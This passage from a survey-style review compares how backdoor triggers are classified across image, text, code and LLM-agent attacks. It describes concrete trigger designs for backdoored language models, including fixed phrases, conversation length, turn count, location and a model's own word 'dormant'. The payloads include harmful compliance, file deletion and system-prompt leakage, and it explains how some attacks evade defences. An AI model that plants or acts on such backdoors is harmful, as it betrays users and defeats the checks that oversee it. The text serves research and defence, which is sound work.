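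An experiment may test a simpler trigger than its label suggests. In Virtual Prompt Injection, a model behaves as if given an extra hidden instruction whenever a chosen scenario comes up, such as a discussion of a particular company. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, however, the trigger for this attack is the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of each instruction, and the date trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2024". A model could learn both as strings, without recognising a topic or interpreting a date.

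The Composite Backdoor Attack spreads its trigger over different parts of a prompt. Liu and colleagues' version uses the words "instantly" and "frankly". Requiring both words makes accidental activation less likely, since a user might easily write one of them. A trigger's parts can also come from different categories. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* combines sentence structure with the subjunctive mood, the form in "if I were you".

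### Conditions in the context

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors triggered by the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal, bureaucratic register. They paired these triggers with seven harmful actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money. The attack success rate was about 100%, and the payload did not appear on inputs without the trigger.

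The four families are less alike than their common heading suggests. The surrounding system can supply an agent with a location or network address, so the user may never mention it. Language and register are properties of the user's text, and a formal register could equally be classed as a style trigger.

Other context conditions depend on the shape of the conversation. In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the length of the input, which can be set as any length above a threshold, a range of lengths or one exact length. This works because a language model needs information about each word's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and that information also varies with length. As few as 90 poisoned samples were enough to implant the backdoor. One payload made the model reveal its system prompt, the developer's instructions that are hidden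 from the user.

If the trigger is a threshold on conversation length, an ordinary user can activate the backdoor without knowing about it, because each question makes the conversation longer.

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, instead used the number of exchanges. Their models behaved normally for eight replies and gave the attacker's response from the ninth onwards. Across four models, the average ASR was 98.10% on the target turns, and 99.96% of the earlier replies were unaffected. A stricter version also required the string "cf", which in their notation is a product of two conditions:

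g(t, u) = 1[t is a target turn] · h(u),

where t is the turn number, u is the user's message, and h(u) is 1 if the message contains "cf" and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only when both conditions hold.

Short tests would miss both a trigger based on conversation length and one based on turn number. Someone who tried only ordinary conversations could also confuse the two, because length and turn number normally rise together. A very long opening message would distinguish them, because it could meet the length condition on the first turn.

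### Explicit and implicit triggers

*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser division into explicit triggers, which are characters, words or sentences, as in the text version of BadNets, and implicit triggers, which are features such as style or sentence structure. Roughly, a trigger is explicit if someone could point to it and delete it. The distinction resembles the one between a patch and a warp in images.

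Synonym attacks are difficult to categorise. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* describes one called LWS, which replaces words in the text with synonyms. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* describes another, BITE, which uses several natural-looking substitutions or insertions. Someone could point to each changed word, which suggests an explicit trigger. But a writer might have chosen any of these words anyway, and in BITE no single word is the whole trigger.

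Context conditions also fit the division poorly. A location that appears nowhere in the text is implicit by the rough test, because there is nothing to delete. But unlike an emotional tone, it may be an exact and very simple condition. The division works best for triggers in the wording of the user's message, and all of Hu and colleagues' examples are of that kind.

### What "invisible" means for text

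*Hidden Killer* and *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* both call their triggers invisible, meaning that readers can see every word but find nothing suspicious. *Hidden Killer* uses sentence structure as its trigger because, according to its abstract, defenders can easily detect extra content in a text.

Li and colleagues' definition for images allows for this, because recognising an input as malicious is different from noticing an unusual feature. The difference is small for a chequered square in the corner of a photograph, because someone who notices the square has reason to ask why it is there. With text, a reader can notice the unusual feature without suspecting an attack at all. Anyone would notice that a request is furious, for example, but most people would conclude that the user was angry.

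Wen and colleagues mention earlier attacks that used invisible characters, which a computer processes but a person doesn't see. Only these triggers are literally invisible. A length trigger needs no suspicious words or hidden characters, so even a careful check of the wording would find nothing wrong.

Zhao and colleagues list three automatic measures of how well a text trigger is hidden: perplexity, the number of errors a grammar checker finds, and a score for how similar the poisoned text is to the original. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, so adding a stray "cf" tends to raise it.

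These measures don't show whether a person would become suspicious. "I watched this movie" is grammatical and expected in a film review, but someone reading the whole training set would see the same sentence repeatedly. Computing a similarity score requires the original text, which a person reading a single message doesn't have. A claim that a text trigger is invisible therefore needs to specify the inspector, as with images, and how many samples the inspector reads.

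### Six aspects of triggers in code

Models that complete or check computer code can have backdoors too. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) describes the triggers for these backdoors under six aspects. A token, mentioned in the last row, is one of the small units, such as a name or a symbol, into which a model divides its input.

| Aspect | Question | Main values |
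|---|---|---|
| Place in the training pipeline | When does the attacker introduce the trigger? | Pretraining, fine-tuning |
| Input features | Does it occupy one part of the input or several, such as code and comments? | Single-feature, multi-feature |
| Place in the training data | Which samples receive it? | Untargeted (random samples), targeted (samples with a certain property) |
| Variability | Does it change between samples? | Fixed, dynamic |
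| Type in code | Does it change what the program does? | Structural (yes), semantic (no) |
| Size | How many tokens does it contain? | Single-token, multi-token |

Hussain and colleagues call these aspects "orthogonal views", because a trigger has a value under each. For example, an attacker might add the same line, a check that ten is greater than five, to every poisoned program. This trigger is fixed, multi-token and single-feature. With a single list of trigger types, a researcher would have to choose one of those labels. Two researchers studying the same trigger might choose differently and appear to have studied different attacks.

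The six aspects are not fully independent, despite being called "orthogonal". A trigger that spans code and comments must contain at least two tokens, so it cannot be single-token. Hussain and colleagues also point out that a targeted trigger counts as multi-feature. If the attacker poisons only files that mention a certain company, the company's name effectively becomes part of the trigger. Two values for each aspect would give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but each of these two rules excludes 16, leaving 32.

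The fifth aspect's categories overlap. Hussain and colleagues define a semantic trigger as one that preserves what the program does, such as a renamed variable, and give added statements as an example of a structural trigger. An added check that ten is greater than five fits both categories, because it is an added statement but always passes, so it doesn't change the result. "Semantic" also has almost the reverse of its usual meaning here. In images and text, a semantic trigger is a meaningful part of the content, while in this scheme it is a change that preserves the program's meaning.

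Dynamic triggers have four subtypes, including grammar-based and distribution-centric triggers. Grammar-based triggers are randomly generated pieces of code that never run. Distribution-centric triggers are generated by a machine-learning model and resemble the rest of the dataset.

A partial trigger is a fragment of a longer trigger that can replace the full trigger in some training samples with little loss of attack success. Hussain and colleagues propose this subtype because the output of some code models barely changes when statements are missing. The definition requires training two models and comparing their attack success rates, so nobody can identify a partial trigger from its appearance alone.

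A parametric trigger has a part that varies and reappears in the model's output. The payload therefore depends on the trigger as well as the correct output y, so the payload map P from the first section, which takes only y, can't describe it.

### Where a trigger enters an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and plans the next step. An agent therefore keeps receiving material from several sources, whereas an image classifier usually receives one picture from one source. This means that triggers for agents can also differ in where they enter.

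*Watch Out for Your Agents!* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a web-shopping agent. In the Query-Attack, the trigger word "sneakers" in the user's request makes the agent search only for Adidas shoes. In the Observation-Attack, the request contains no trigger. The agent searches normally, but if Adidas products appear in the results, it picks one without considering whether another product is better.

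Yang and colleagues' Thought-Attack makes the agent work in a way the attacker prefers, such as always using the same translation service, while its final answer stays correct. This category describes a payload and doesn't specify where the trigger enters, so their three categories aren't a list of trigger locations. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) distinguishes more simply between a trigger in the user's instruction and one in the environment, such as a particular file in a directory.

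The trigger's location affects who activates the backdoor. Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker usually activates a traditional language-model backdoor, because only the attacker knows the trigger. But any customer might ask for sneakers, and a customer who never mentions Adidas can still encounter the trigger in the search results.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) treats agent backdoors and indirect prompt injection as the same thing. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The two can look identical from outside because in both cases the agent reads something and misbehaves. But a backdoor is a rule already in the model, while prompt injection can work on a model that nobody has tampered with. Giving the same document to a clean model would help tell them apart, as it does for positive image triggers.

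### BackdoorAgent's comparison by channel

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, built a common test framework around three channels. At each step t the agent produces a plan p, retrieves material m from memory, and receives a result o from a tool or the environment. All three become part of the context x that it reads at the next step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ∪ {pₜ, mₜ, oₜ}.

A trigger in a retrieved document can therefore affect the agent's plans several steps later. The three channels do not include the user's query, so a complete list of trigger locations has to combine this scheme with Yang and colleagues' scheme.

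To simulate an attack, the framework replaces one component with a tampered version and keeps the other two. For instance, memory might return poisoned documents. The language model does not have to contain a hidden rule, so "backdoor" has a broader meaning here than in most image papers.

Feng and colleagues ran seven existing attacks on agents for four tasks: answering questions, writing code, using websites and driving. BadChain and BadAgent use the planning channel. PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG and AgentPoison use memory, and AdvAgent and DemonAgent use tools. The average ASRs for each family of models were:

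| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 77.97% | 60.28% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 54.82% | 23.07% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 75.39% | 48.98% |
| Qwen | 35.41% | 55.45% | 54.45% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 38.91% | 42.20% |

The GPT figures are average success rates, although the abstract presents them as rates of "trigger persistence". Measuring persistence would require checking whether the trigger was still present at later steps.

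Memory has the highest average in four of the five families, and Feng and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends more on the channel than on the task. Their detailed results support this less strongly than the averages do. For GPT models, the tools figure combines about 88% for AdvAgent with about 33% for DemonAgent. This gap of 55 percentage points within one channel is larger than the 34-point gap between planning and memory. The planning figure comes from BadChain alone, because they did not run BadAgent on the GPT models. The task also matters a great deal, since TrojanRAG, using the same channel, succeeded about 92% of the time on the GPT coding agents and about 35% on the question-answering agents.

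The averages also leave out the website task, where BadChain succeeded 97.39% of the time against Claude and none of the other attacks worked. Including it would raise Claude's average for planning from about 10% to 32% and lower the averages for memory to 41% and tools to 17%, so planning would rank above tools. The channel is a useful description of an attack, but these numbers don't show that one channel is generally more dangerous than another.

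### Answer-side triggers

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) created a backdoor whose trigger appears in the model's own earlier reply, whereas many descriptions of language-model backdoors assume that the trigger is in what the user writes. Their main trigger is the word "dormant". A user asks a harmless question, perhaps about volcanoes or bank accounts, and the model happens to use the word in its answer. If the user then makes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, the backdoored model complies, even if neither of the user's messages contains the word.

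In form, this is the simplest kind of text trigger, a single word. It is explicit under Hu and colleagues' division and would be fixed under the code scheme. But these categories don't record who wrote the word. A filter that checks only the user's messages would miss it, even if the filter's operator knew which word to look for.

The difficulty arises partly because "input" can mean what the user writes or everything the model reads. Before each reply, the model reads the whole conversation, including its own previous answers, so "Dormant" is in the model's input even though it was never in the user's. If x stands for the whole conversation, the usual definition of a trigger still works, and "model's earlier reply" becomes another trigger location alongside the user's query, the plan, memory and tools. This new location is closest to the planning channel in BackdoorAgent, where the agent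 also reads text it wrote.

The harmless first question is unlikely to be the trigger itself, even though Zhang and colleagues chose such questions to draw out the word "dormant". When the model answered one without using the word, it refused the later harmful request in 82.67% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the poisoning rate.

The attacker cannot be certain that the word will appear, which complicates the success rate. In the main tests it appeared in 22% to 65% of first replies. Zhang and colleagues count only the conversations where it did:

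ASR = (unsafe second replies after a first reply with the trigger) / (harmful requests after a first reply with the trigger).

For Gemma at a 5% poisoning rate, this ASR was 100%, but the trigger appeared only 22% of the time, so an attacker using the same questions would have activated the backdoor in roughly 22% of conversations. For LLaMA 2 at the same rate, the figure is 60% of 93.75%, or about 56%.

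Zhang and colleagues chose questions that did not always lead the model to say "dormant", so that they could also measure what happened without the word. They report that better questions can produce it nearly every time, so they treat the ASR as the success rate of the whole attack. That is reasonable for an attacker who can ask those better questions, but it would overstate the danger to an ordinary user, whose questions may never lead the model to say the word.

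## How trigger type differs from labelling, target and attacker access

Two attackers can use the same trigger to plant very different backdoors. An attacker who chooses a square in the corner of an image as the trigger must still decide whether to change the labels of the poisoned samples, what the model should output when the square is present, and which images the square should work on. The attacker's access to the data and the training process limits these choices. Lists of trigger types often include these choices and the attacker's access, although none of them is a property of the trigger.

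Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, list five variants of backdoor attack. Only two describe the trigger, one by its size, shape and position and the other by its transparency. The other three concern whether the trigger works on every class, and whether several triggers lead to the same label or to different ones. Li and colleagues put all-to-all attacks, which have many target classes, in the same table as visible and semantic attacks. They also treat clean-label attacks as a kind of invisible attack, so they have no category for a clean-label attack with a visible trigger, which is how Wu and colleagues classify Turner and colleagues' attack.

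The square from the CIFAR-10 example could serve at least five kinds of attack.

| Attack | Training images with the square | Effect of the square at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, one target | Images from other classes, relabelled "bird" | Everything becomes a bird |
| Clean-label, one target | Birds, labelled "bird" | Everything becomes a bird |
| All-to-all | Images from every class, relabelled as the next class | A bird becomes a cat, and a cat becomes a deer |
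| Source-specific | Trucks relabelled "bird", and other images with correct labels | Only trucks become birds |
| Horizontal | Snowy scenes relabelled "bird", and scenes without snow with correct labels | Only objects in snow become birds |

Wu and colleagues' table of attacks separates most of these differences, with columns for the trigger, the labelling and the attacker's access. BadNets differs from Turner and colleagues' attack only in the labelling column. But the table has no column for source dependence, so BadNets and TaCT, a source-specific attack, have identical entries.

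### Labelling strategy

The dirty-label and clean-label attacks both make the model classify a truck with the square as a bird. They differ in the training set, so the labelling strategy can't be identified from the trigger alone. Turner and colleagues' experiments showed that the labelling strategy affects how easily the model learns the backdoor.

Many clean-label attacks alter the poisoned images in special ways. These alterations are part of the poisoning method, though they may make clean-label attacks look like a trigger type. Turner and colleagues, for example, made the objects in the poisoned images harder to recognise, but at test time the attacker adds only the trigger, a square.

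Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, distinguish dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker labels the poisoned samples, from clean-label attacks, in which the legitimate trainer does. This definition ties labelling to access. An attacker who uploads photographs for other people to label has to use a clean-label attack, but one who trains the model has little reason to, because the user never sees the altered training set. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, also note that clean-label poisoning matters less when the attacker trains the model, although they too list it among the trigger types.

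### Target mappings

In an all-to-one attack, the payload map P gives the same class for every y. The usual all-to-all attack, which Gu and colleagues tried on digits, moves each class up by one:

P(y) = (y + 1) mod K,

where K is the number of classes, numbered from 0. The "mod K" sends the last class back to the first, so on CIFAR-10 a truck becomes an aeroplane.

Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet's warp with both mappings and kept the rest of the set-up the same. In the results below, GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs. CelebA contains images of faces, which Nguyen and Tran sorted into eight classes by whether each person wore make-up, was smiling and had an open mouth.

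| Dataset | ASR, all-to-one | ASR, all-to-all | Clean accuracy of the all-to-all model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.86% | 95.90% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.55% | 93.36% | 94.43% |
| GTSRB | 98.78% | 98.31% | 99.39% |
| CelebA | 99.33% | 78.58% | 78.73% |

The particular warp is unlikely to explain the six-point drop on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and Tran trained eight all-to-one models on that dataset with eight random warps, and the ASR averaged 99.40%, with a spread of only 0.21 points. They attribute the lower all-to-all figures to the target changing from input to input. The last column suggests a more specific reason. An all-to-one model can output the target class without recognising what is in the image, but an all-to-all model has to recognise a cat before it can call it a deer. Its ASR is therefore unlikely to rise much above its clean accuracy, and on CelebA the two are almost equal.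 A patch with an ASR of 99% in an all-to-one attack isn't necessarily a better trigger than a warp with 79% in an all-to-all attack, because the all-to-all task is harder.

Li and colleagues report that all-to-all attacks can get past many defences that look for a single target class.

Gao and colleagues' variants with several triggers change the mapping in another way. The triggers might all lead to "bird", giving the attacker several ways to activate the same payload. Or each trigger might have its own target, with a square for "bird" and a stripe for "ship". The second arrangement has many targets, like an all-to-all attack, but the attacker selects the target by choosing a trigger. An all-to-all attack has one trigger, and the original class determines the target.

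*IU* (2026) describes a multi-target attack whose triggers depend on the class and are designed to be imperceptible. It argues that existing defences work against "single-target or visible triggers" but may not work against attacks like this. That phrase combines the number of targets with the visibility of the trigger. If a defence catches a visible square with one target but misses a faint pattern with many, either difference could be the reason. Testing the faint pattern with a single target would help separate the two effects.

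### Source dependence

A source-agnostic backdoor responds to the trigger on images of any class, while a source-specific one responds only on images from classes the attacker has chosen. *BadPatches* (2025) and a review of defences by Abad and colleagues define an attack as source-specific if the attacker takes all the poisoned samples from a particular class.

An experiment by Tang, Wang and colleagues in *Demon in the Variant* (2019) shows why this definition can mislead. They put a box-shaped trigger on 200 traffic signs from one class and relabelled them, poisoning 0.5% of the training set. The trigger worked on 99.6% of test images from that class, but also on 54.6% of images across all classes. Poisoning 2,000 images from the same class raised the overall figure to 67.1%, and poisoning 2,000 from ten classes raised it to 95.8%. The model had mostly learned to respond to the box, whatever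 sign was behind it. When Tang and colleagues put the box on random images that belonged to none of the classes, the model trained with only 200 poisoned samples still gave the target label 98.7% of the time.

They made the backdoor source-specific by adding "cover images", which have the trigger but come from other classes and keep their correct labels. The model then has to learn to respond to the trigger only when it appears with a certain kind of sign. With 2% of the training set relabelled and another 0.1% used as cover images, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. This is the TaCT attack, which is indistinguishable from BadNets in Wu and colleagues' table.

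Source dependence is therefore better defined by what the finished model does. Papers reporting ASR also have to specify which images count. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes. If they were equally common, success rates of 97% on one class and 12.1% on the others would average only about 14%, which is a sign of success for a source-specific attack.

### The horizontal class backdoor

Ma and colleagues describe a "horizontal class backdoor", which depends on a feature shared across classes. In one of their examples, a face-recognition system misidentifies people with the trigger only when they are smiling. They call both source-agnostic and source-specific backdoors "vertical", because the trigger works on any image from an affected class.

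If E is the set of images with the extra feature, the backdoored model f should behave as follows:

- f(T(x)) = the target class, if x is in E;
- f(T(x)) = y, the correct class, if x is not in E.

Ma and colleagues argue that trigger type describes how the attacker changes the input and backdoor type describes what the model does in response, so the two can vary independently. To test this, they used a plain white square in a fixed position for nearly all their experiments. With poisoned data alone, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 92.6% and 99.2% on digits, traffic signs and faces. The square also worked on some images without the extra feature that the backdoor was meant to require, including up to 9.6% of them when that feature was a smile. A warp and a reflection gave broadly similar results on traffic signs, though the square did best.

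They then tried eleven defences. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small patch. It missed every backdoored model they tested. Neural Cleanse assumes the trigger works on every image, but the square in a horizontal backdoor has no effect on images without the extra feature. STRIP blends each incoming image with others and checks whether the prediction hardly changes. It missed at least 99.5% of the triggered traffic signs and 63% to 79% of the triggered faces, depending on the settings.

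Some defences partly worked. SCAn, which Tang and colleagues built to detect both source-specific and ordinary attacks, caught 38% of the poisoned traffic-sign datasets. MM-BD missed three of ten models at first, and all ten only after Ma and colleagues held the attack success rate down to about 90%. MOTH removed the backdoor completely from one group of traffic-sign models, but their clean accuracy fell to 47.4%. Still, a white square is among the easiest triggers for defences to find in an ordinary attack, so most of the evasion probably comes from the condition attached to it.

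It is debatable whether that condition is separate from the trigger. The square and the smile could be seen as a single trigger in two parts, which would make this an ordinary source-agnostic backdoor. Gu and colleagues' definition of a trigger as a property of inputs allows this reading, and Ma and colleagues say that the extra feature can be considered part of the trigger. Their distinction is clearest when the attacker adds one feature, such as the square, and the other is already in the image. It is less clear in their object-detection experiment, where the model failed to detect people in a particular blue T-shirt when it was raining. Ma and colleagues call the T-shirt the trigger and the rain the extra feature, but both are ordinary parts of the scene, and the names could be swapped.

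Either description works for comparing attacks if it records both parts. Calling the attack "a white-square trigger" without mentioning the smile would make it look the same as BadNets.

### Three access scenarios

Li and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a user relies on a third party. The inference pipeline, in the last column, is everything done around the model while it is in use, such as processing an image before the model receives it.

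| What comes from the stranger | What the attacker can change | What the defender can change |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Training data | Training data, training schedule, model and inference pipeline |
| Training platform | Training data and schedule | Trained model and inference pipeline |
| Trained model | Training data, schedule and model | Inference pipeline, and the model if the user has its files |

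With each row, the attacker can do more and the defender less. A dishonest platform or model supplier can also carry out any attack that needs only a poisoned dataset, since either can poison data. Defences carry over in the opposite direction, so a user who trained the model can apply any defence that would work on a downloaded one and can also check the training data.

Gao and colleagues use six categories of access, including tampering with a model after deployment. Li and colleagues describe one such attack, which misled a CIFAR-10 model by flipping 84 bits out of the 88 million that store its parameters. An attack like this may use a visible square as its trigger, but it has no poisoning rate to compare with that of BadNets.

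Two attacks with invisible triggers can solve different problems if the attackers have different access. An attacker who can only poison a dataset may know nothing about the model that will be trained on it, and has to poison few enough images to avoid attention and make them pass inspection. An attacker who controls training can poison any amount of data, change the loss function, which scores the model's errors during training, and check the result before handing over the model. Their trigger has to escape notice only when the model is in use. A higher ASR for the second attack therefore doesn't make it a better version of the first, and users who train on downloaded data are still exposed to the first.

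Ma and colleagues' results show how much attacker access alone can affect an attack's performance. With the same trigger, a white square plus a smile as the extra feature, the attack success rate was 92.6% when the attacker could only poison data and 99.2% when the attacker also controlled training and added terms to the loss function. The share of unsmiling faces on which the square wrongly activated the backdoor fell from 9.6% to 0.4%.

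### How researchers classify WaNet

An attack's access category can be uncertain, as it is for WaNet. Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker with "total control over the training process" who delivers a finished model, and Wu and colleagues accordingly list WaNet as an attack with training control. But Abbasi and colleagues list it under dataset poisoning, next to BadNets. In a study of trigger characteristics, Abad and colleagues compare WaNet with BadNets and SSBA under one threat model, in which the attacker can alter only a small part of the training data.

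Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, found that WaNet alters only the training data and leaves the loss function, training schedule and model structure unchanged, so they reimplemented it as a pure poisoning attack. Both classifications have some basis, because researchers can assume more access than their attack needs. But Nguyen and Tran's procedure warps and relabels about 10% of the images and warps another 20% differently while keeping their correct labels. An attacker who could only poison data would have to alter a large share of the dataset, nearly a third, to reproduce it.

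WaNet also changed when Huang and colleagues moved it to 30 ImageNet classes. The original warp was too weak there, so they used a stronger and much finer one. They also left out the correctly labelled warped images, because including them cut the attack success rate from 96.22% to 31.72%. Nguyen and Tran's CIFAR-10 models had been just as successful without those images, but Neural Cleanse had detected their backdoors. The ImageNet version was still called WaNet, but its warp, training data and threat model all differed from the original's.

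## The argument for a shared categorisation

As WaNet shows, papers can use one name for quite different attacks. A shared categorisation is one remedy. If every paper described its attack by the same properties, readers could tell which results belong together without relying on the name. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An attack's results depend on properties of its trigger.
2. Different authors would put the same attack in the same category.
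3. Attacks in the same category behave alike when they meet the same defence.
4. Researchers can match, or at least report, the other differences between experiments, such as the data, the model, the poisoning rate and the attacker's access.

If all four premises are true, readers can pool results from different papers, spot kinds of trigger that nobody has tested, and judge how broadly a defence's claim applies. These benefits don't all depend on the same premises, so a categorisation could serve one purpose well and another badly.

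### Reasons from three surveys

Li and colleagues hoped that their categories would help people "better identify the properties and limitations of each method" and so design better methods. They also come close to stating premise 1, writing that the effectiveness of poisoning attacks is closely related to their trigger patterns. Some of the clearest support comes from Turner and colleagues, whose faint corner pattern worked far better on the same trained model once they made it fully visible. Premise 1 is therefore fairly safe, but it is weak because it leaves open whether the properties in published schemes are the ones that matter.

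Hussain and colleagues wanted to draw lessons from earlier work on code models but found the papers hard to compare, because they used different model sizes, training settings and tasks, and defined basic terms differently. One study they cite counts every wrong answer on an altered input as a successful attack, while the paper on AFRAIDOOR, an attack on code models, counts only the answer the attacker chose. Suppose a model receives 100 triggered inputs and gives the right answer to 60, the attacker's answer to 25 and some other wrong answer to 15. The success rate is 40% by the first definition and 25% by the second. Sorting triggers into types would not fix this, but Hussain and colleagues define the measures as well as the triggers.

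Guo and colleagues found "only few and scattered attempts" to categorise the field systematically. They organised their own overview by how much control the attacker has over training and what the defender can inspect, so that they could judge attacks and defences in the situations where people would use them. They then divide attacks by whether the attacker changes the labels, which puts BadNets' square and WaNet's warp under the same heading. Li and colleagues list this overview among those that classify attacks "simply by the adversary capabilities", and present their own categories as an improvement. The two approaches are compatible, because Premise 4 requires any scheme to record the attacker's access.

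### What each use requires

The least demanding use of a shared categorisation is checking which kinds of trigger have been studied, because it needs only agreed labels. Hussain and colleagues charted the triggers in ten papers, six of which poisoned the training data of code models. All six used fixed triggers, two used targeted triggers, and none used partial triggers. Readers can see this gap without comparing success rates, so it doesn't matter that the papers attacked different models on different tasks.

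Without agreed labels, readers can disagree about which kinds of trigger a test covers. If someone tests a defence on BadNets, Blended and WaNet, whether the test includes a sample-specific trigger depends on how the reader classifies WaNet. A gap in coverage also matters only if the property used to sort the triggers affects results. Sorting them by colour, for example, would leave many gaps that few people would want to fill.

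Predicting which attacks a defence will stop requires premise 3, that attacks in one category respond alike. There is good reason to expect this in some cases, because many defences exploit one particular property of the trigger. Abbasi and colleagues describe SentiNet, a defence that finds the region of an image that most influenced the model, transplants it onto other images and checks whether the model misclassifies those too. This should work on a small patch that is the same on every image, whatever its colour or shape, but fail on WaNet, which has no region to cut out, and on the input-aware attack, whose patterns don't work on other images. Abbasi and colleagues therefore sort defences in the same way as attacks, so that readers can see which attacks each defence might counter and which have no defence.

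But many defences also depend on things other than the trigger. Guo and colleagues list the assumptions of four defences that search the training set for poisoned samples. Only one assumes something about the trigger, that it is a single pixel. Two of the others assume that the attacker has poisoned only a small share of the data, and the third assumes a clean-label attack.

Activation clustering is one of the two defences that assume a small poisoned share. It splits each class into two groups according to the model's internal activations, and one version treats a group as poisoned if its share of the class falls below a set threshold of at most 30%. In the CIFAR-10 example, a third of the "bird" class is poisoned, so this rule would miss the attack even if the split were perfect. With 500 relabelled images instead of 2,500, the poisoned share would be about 9%, and the rule could catch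 the same square in the same corner. A claim that activation clustering "works on patches" is therefore incomplete without the poisoning rate.

Pooling success rates needs all four premises. Imagine a reader who collects the ASRs of several faint, whole-image triggers and averages them to get a typical figure. If the trigger made no difference to results, there would be no reason to group the attacks this way. If authors disagreed about which triggers count as faint, the average would depend on whose labels the reader used. If one attack in the group scored 95% against a defence and another 15%, the average of 55% would describe neither. And if the first attacker had poisoned ten times as much data, the gap might have nothing to do with the triggers. (Premise 3 concerns attacks that face a defence. Pooling results from undefended models needs the same assumption about those.)

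Premise 4 allows researchers to match conditions or report them, but reporting is much less useful for pooling. If two papers report poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, a reader still can't combine their results without knowing how the ASR changes between those rates. Li and colleagues recommend that everyone test on the same well-known datasets, which would match one condition. Abbasi and colleagues recommend publishing results at several poisoning rates and trigger strengths, which would make it more likely that two papers share a setting.

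### Single lists and independent properties

A categorisation can give each attack either one label from a single list of types or a value for each of several independent properties.

Backdoor papers often use their own short lists of attack types. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) divides attacks into two types. Input-space attacks use a simple pattern such as a white patch, and feature-space attacks use complex transformations to make triggers that people can't see. A list like this is easy to remember and puts many attacks in each group. However, the second type is defined by both how the attacker makes the trigger and whether people can see it. The input-aware attack uses a trained network to produce patterns that are easy to see, so it fits neither type well.

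Li and colleagues' summary of attacks is closer to a set of independent properties. The first combines visibility and labelling and has three values: visible, invisible with changed labels, and invisible with correct labels. The other six have two values each. Four of these are whether the trigger is optimised, whether it is semantic, whether it is sample-specific and whether it is physical. The other two are whether the attack has one target or many and whether the attacker knows the training data. Together, the seven properties allow up to 3 × 2⁶ = 192 combinations.

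With so many combinations, attacks that match on every property are likely to be quite similar, which supports premise 3. But most combinations will contain few or no attacks, so there will be little to pool. Authors also have more chances to disagree. If two authors agreed on each of the seven judgements 95% of the time, independently of the other judgements, they would agree on the whole description about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70).

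Readers rarely need the whole description of a trigger. Someone who wants to know whether SentiNet will catch a new attack can start by checking whether the trigger is local and the same on every image, and ignore its other properties. When two authors disagree about one property, readers can see which one it is and still use the others. With a single list of categories, the same disagreement would lead the two authors to put the attack in different categories.

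### Objections and replies

Any fixed list will go out of date as new attacks appear. This is hard to avoid because researchers have little reason to record a property until an attack varies it. When nearly all image attacks used one pattern for every image, a "sample-agnostic" column would have had the same entry for nearly every attack. More recently, Zhang and colleagues' answer-side trigger made it important to record who wrote the trigger word, which had not been necessary in earlier schemes for text.

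Hussain and colleagues accept that their scheme is incomplete and encourage others to look for more kinds of trigger or further aspects. Schemes based on independent properties are easier to extend, because adding a property doesn't change existing entries, while a new type in a single list may overlap with several old ones. Somebody still has to classify older attacks by the new property, and earlier averages may have combined attacks that it separates. A scheme also needs a rule for what to leave out. Hussain and colleagues considered "soft-prompting" triggers, which affect a model only while it is in use. They could have placed these under one of their six aspects, but excluded them because they don't change the model's weights.

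Another problem is that one attack can fit several categories, though this is often harmless. The square trigger in BadNets is visible, local and non-semantic, and a scheme that treats these as separate properties can record all three. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that one work may come under several headings for this reason.

The harder cases are attacks that seem to have two values of the same property. For example, researchers could call WaNet either sample-agnostic or sample-specific. Adding more properties doesn't remove overlaps within a property. Abbasi and colleagues treat trigger type as one of several dimensions, but still discuss faint overlays both as blended triggers and as input transformations. A written rule for borderline cases would help, as would allowing researchers to answer "both". Premise 2 depends on a separate question, which is how often authors actually disagree.

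A table of categories might also lead researchers to invent attacks to fill its empty cells, whether or not any attacker would use them. This could happen with Hussain and colleagues' partial trigger, a type they defined themselves and then recommended that others investigate. With 192 combinations, a researcher could always find a new one. Meanwhile, Li and colleagues thought that semantic and physical attacks were more serious threats in practice, and that research on them lagged far behind.

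Li and colleagues used their categories to point out a neglected threat, but the categories alone couldn't show that this gap mattered more than others. For that, they needed some idea of what attackers can do in practice. Guo and colleagues' questions about who controls the training process and who can inspect the data would help to identify which gaps are worth filling.

An unrealistic attack can still be informative. The input-aware attack needed control over training and had visible triggers, which Li and colleagues thought greatly reduced its real-world threat. It still got past many defences because they relied on every image carrying the same pattern. SSBA later achieved sample-specific triggers that were invisible and needed only poisoned data. Defenders who had dismissed the earlier attack as impractical would have had less warning of the later one.

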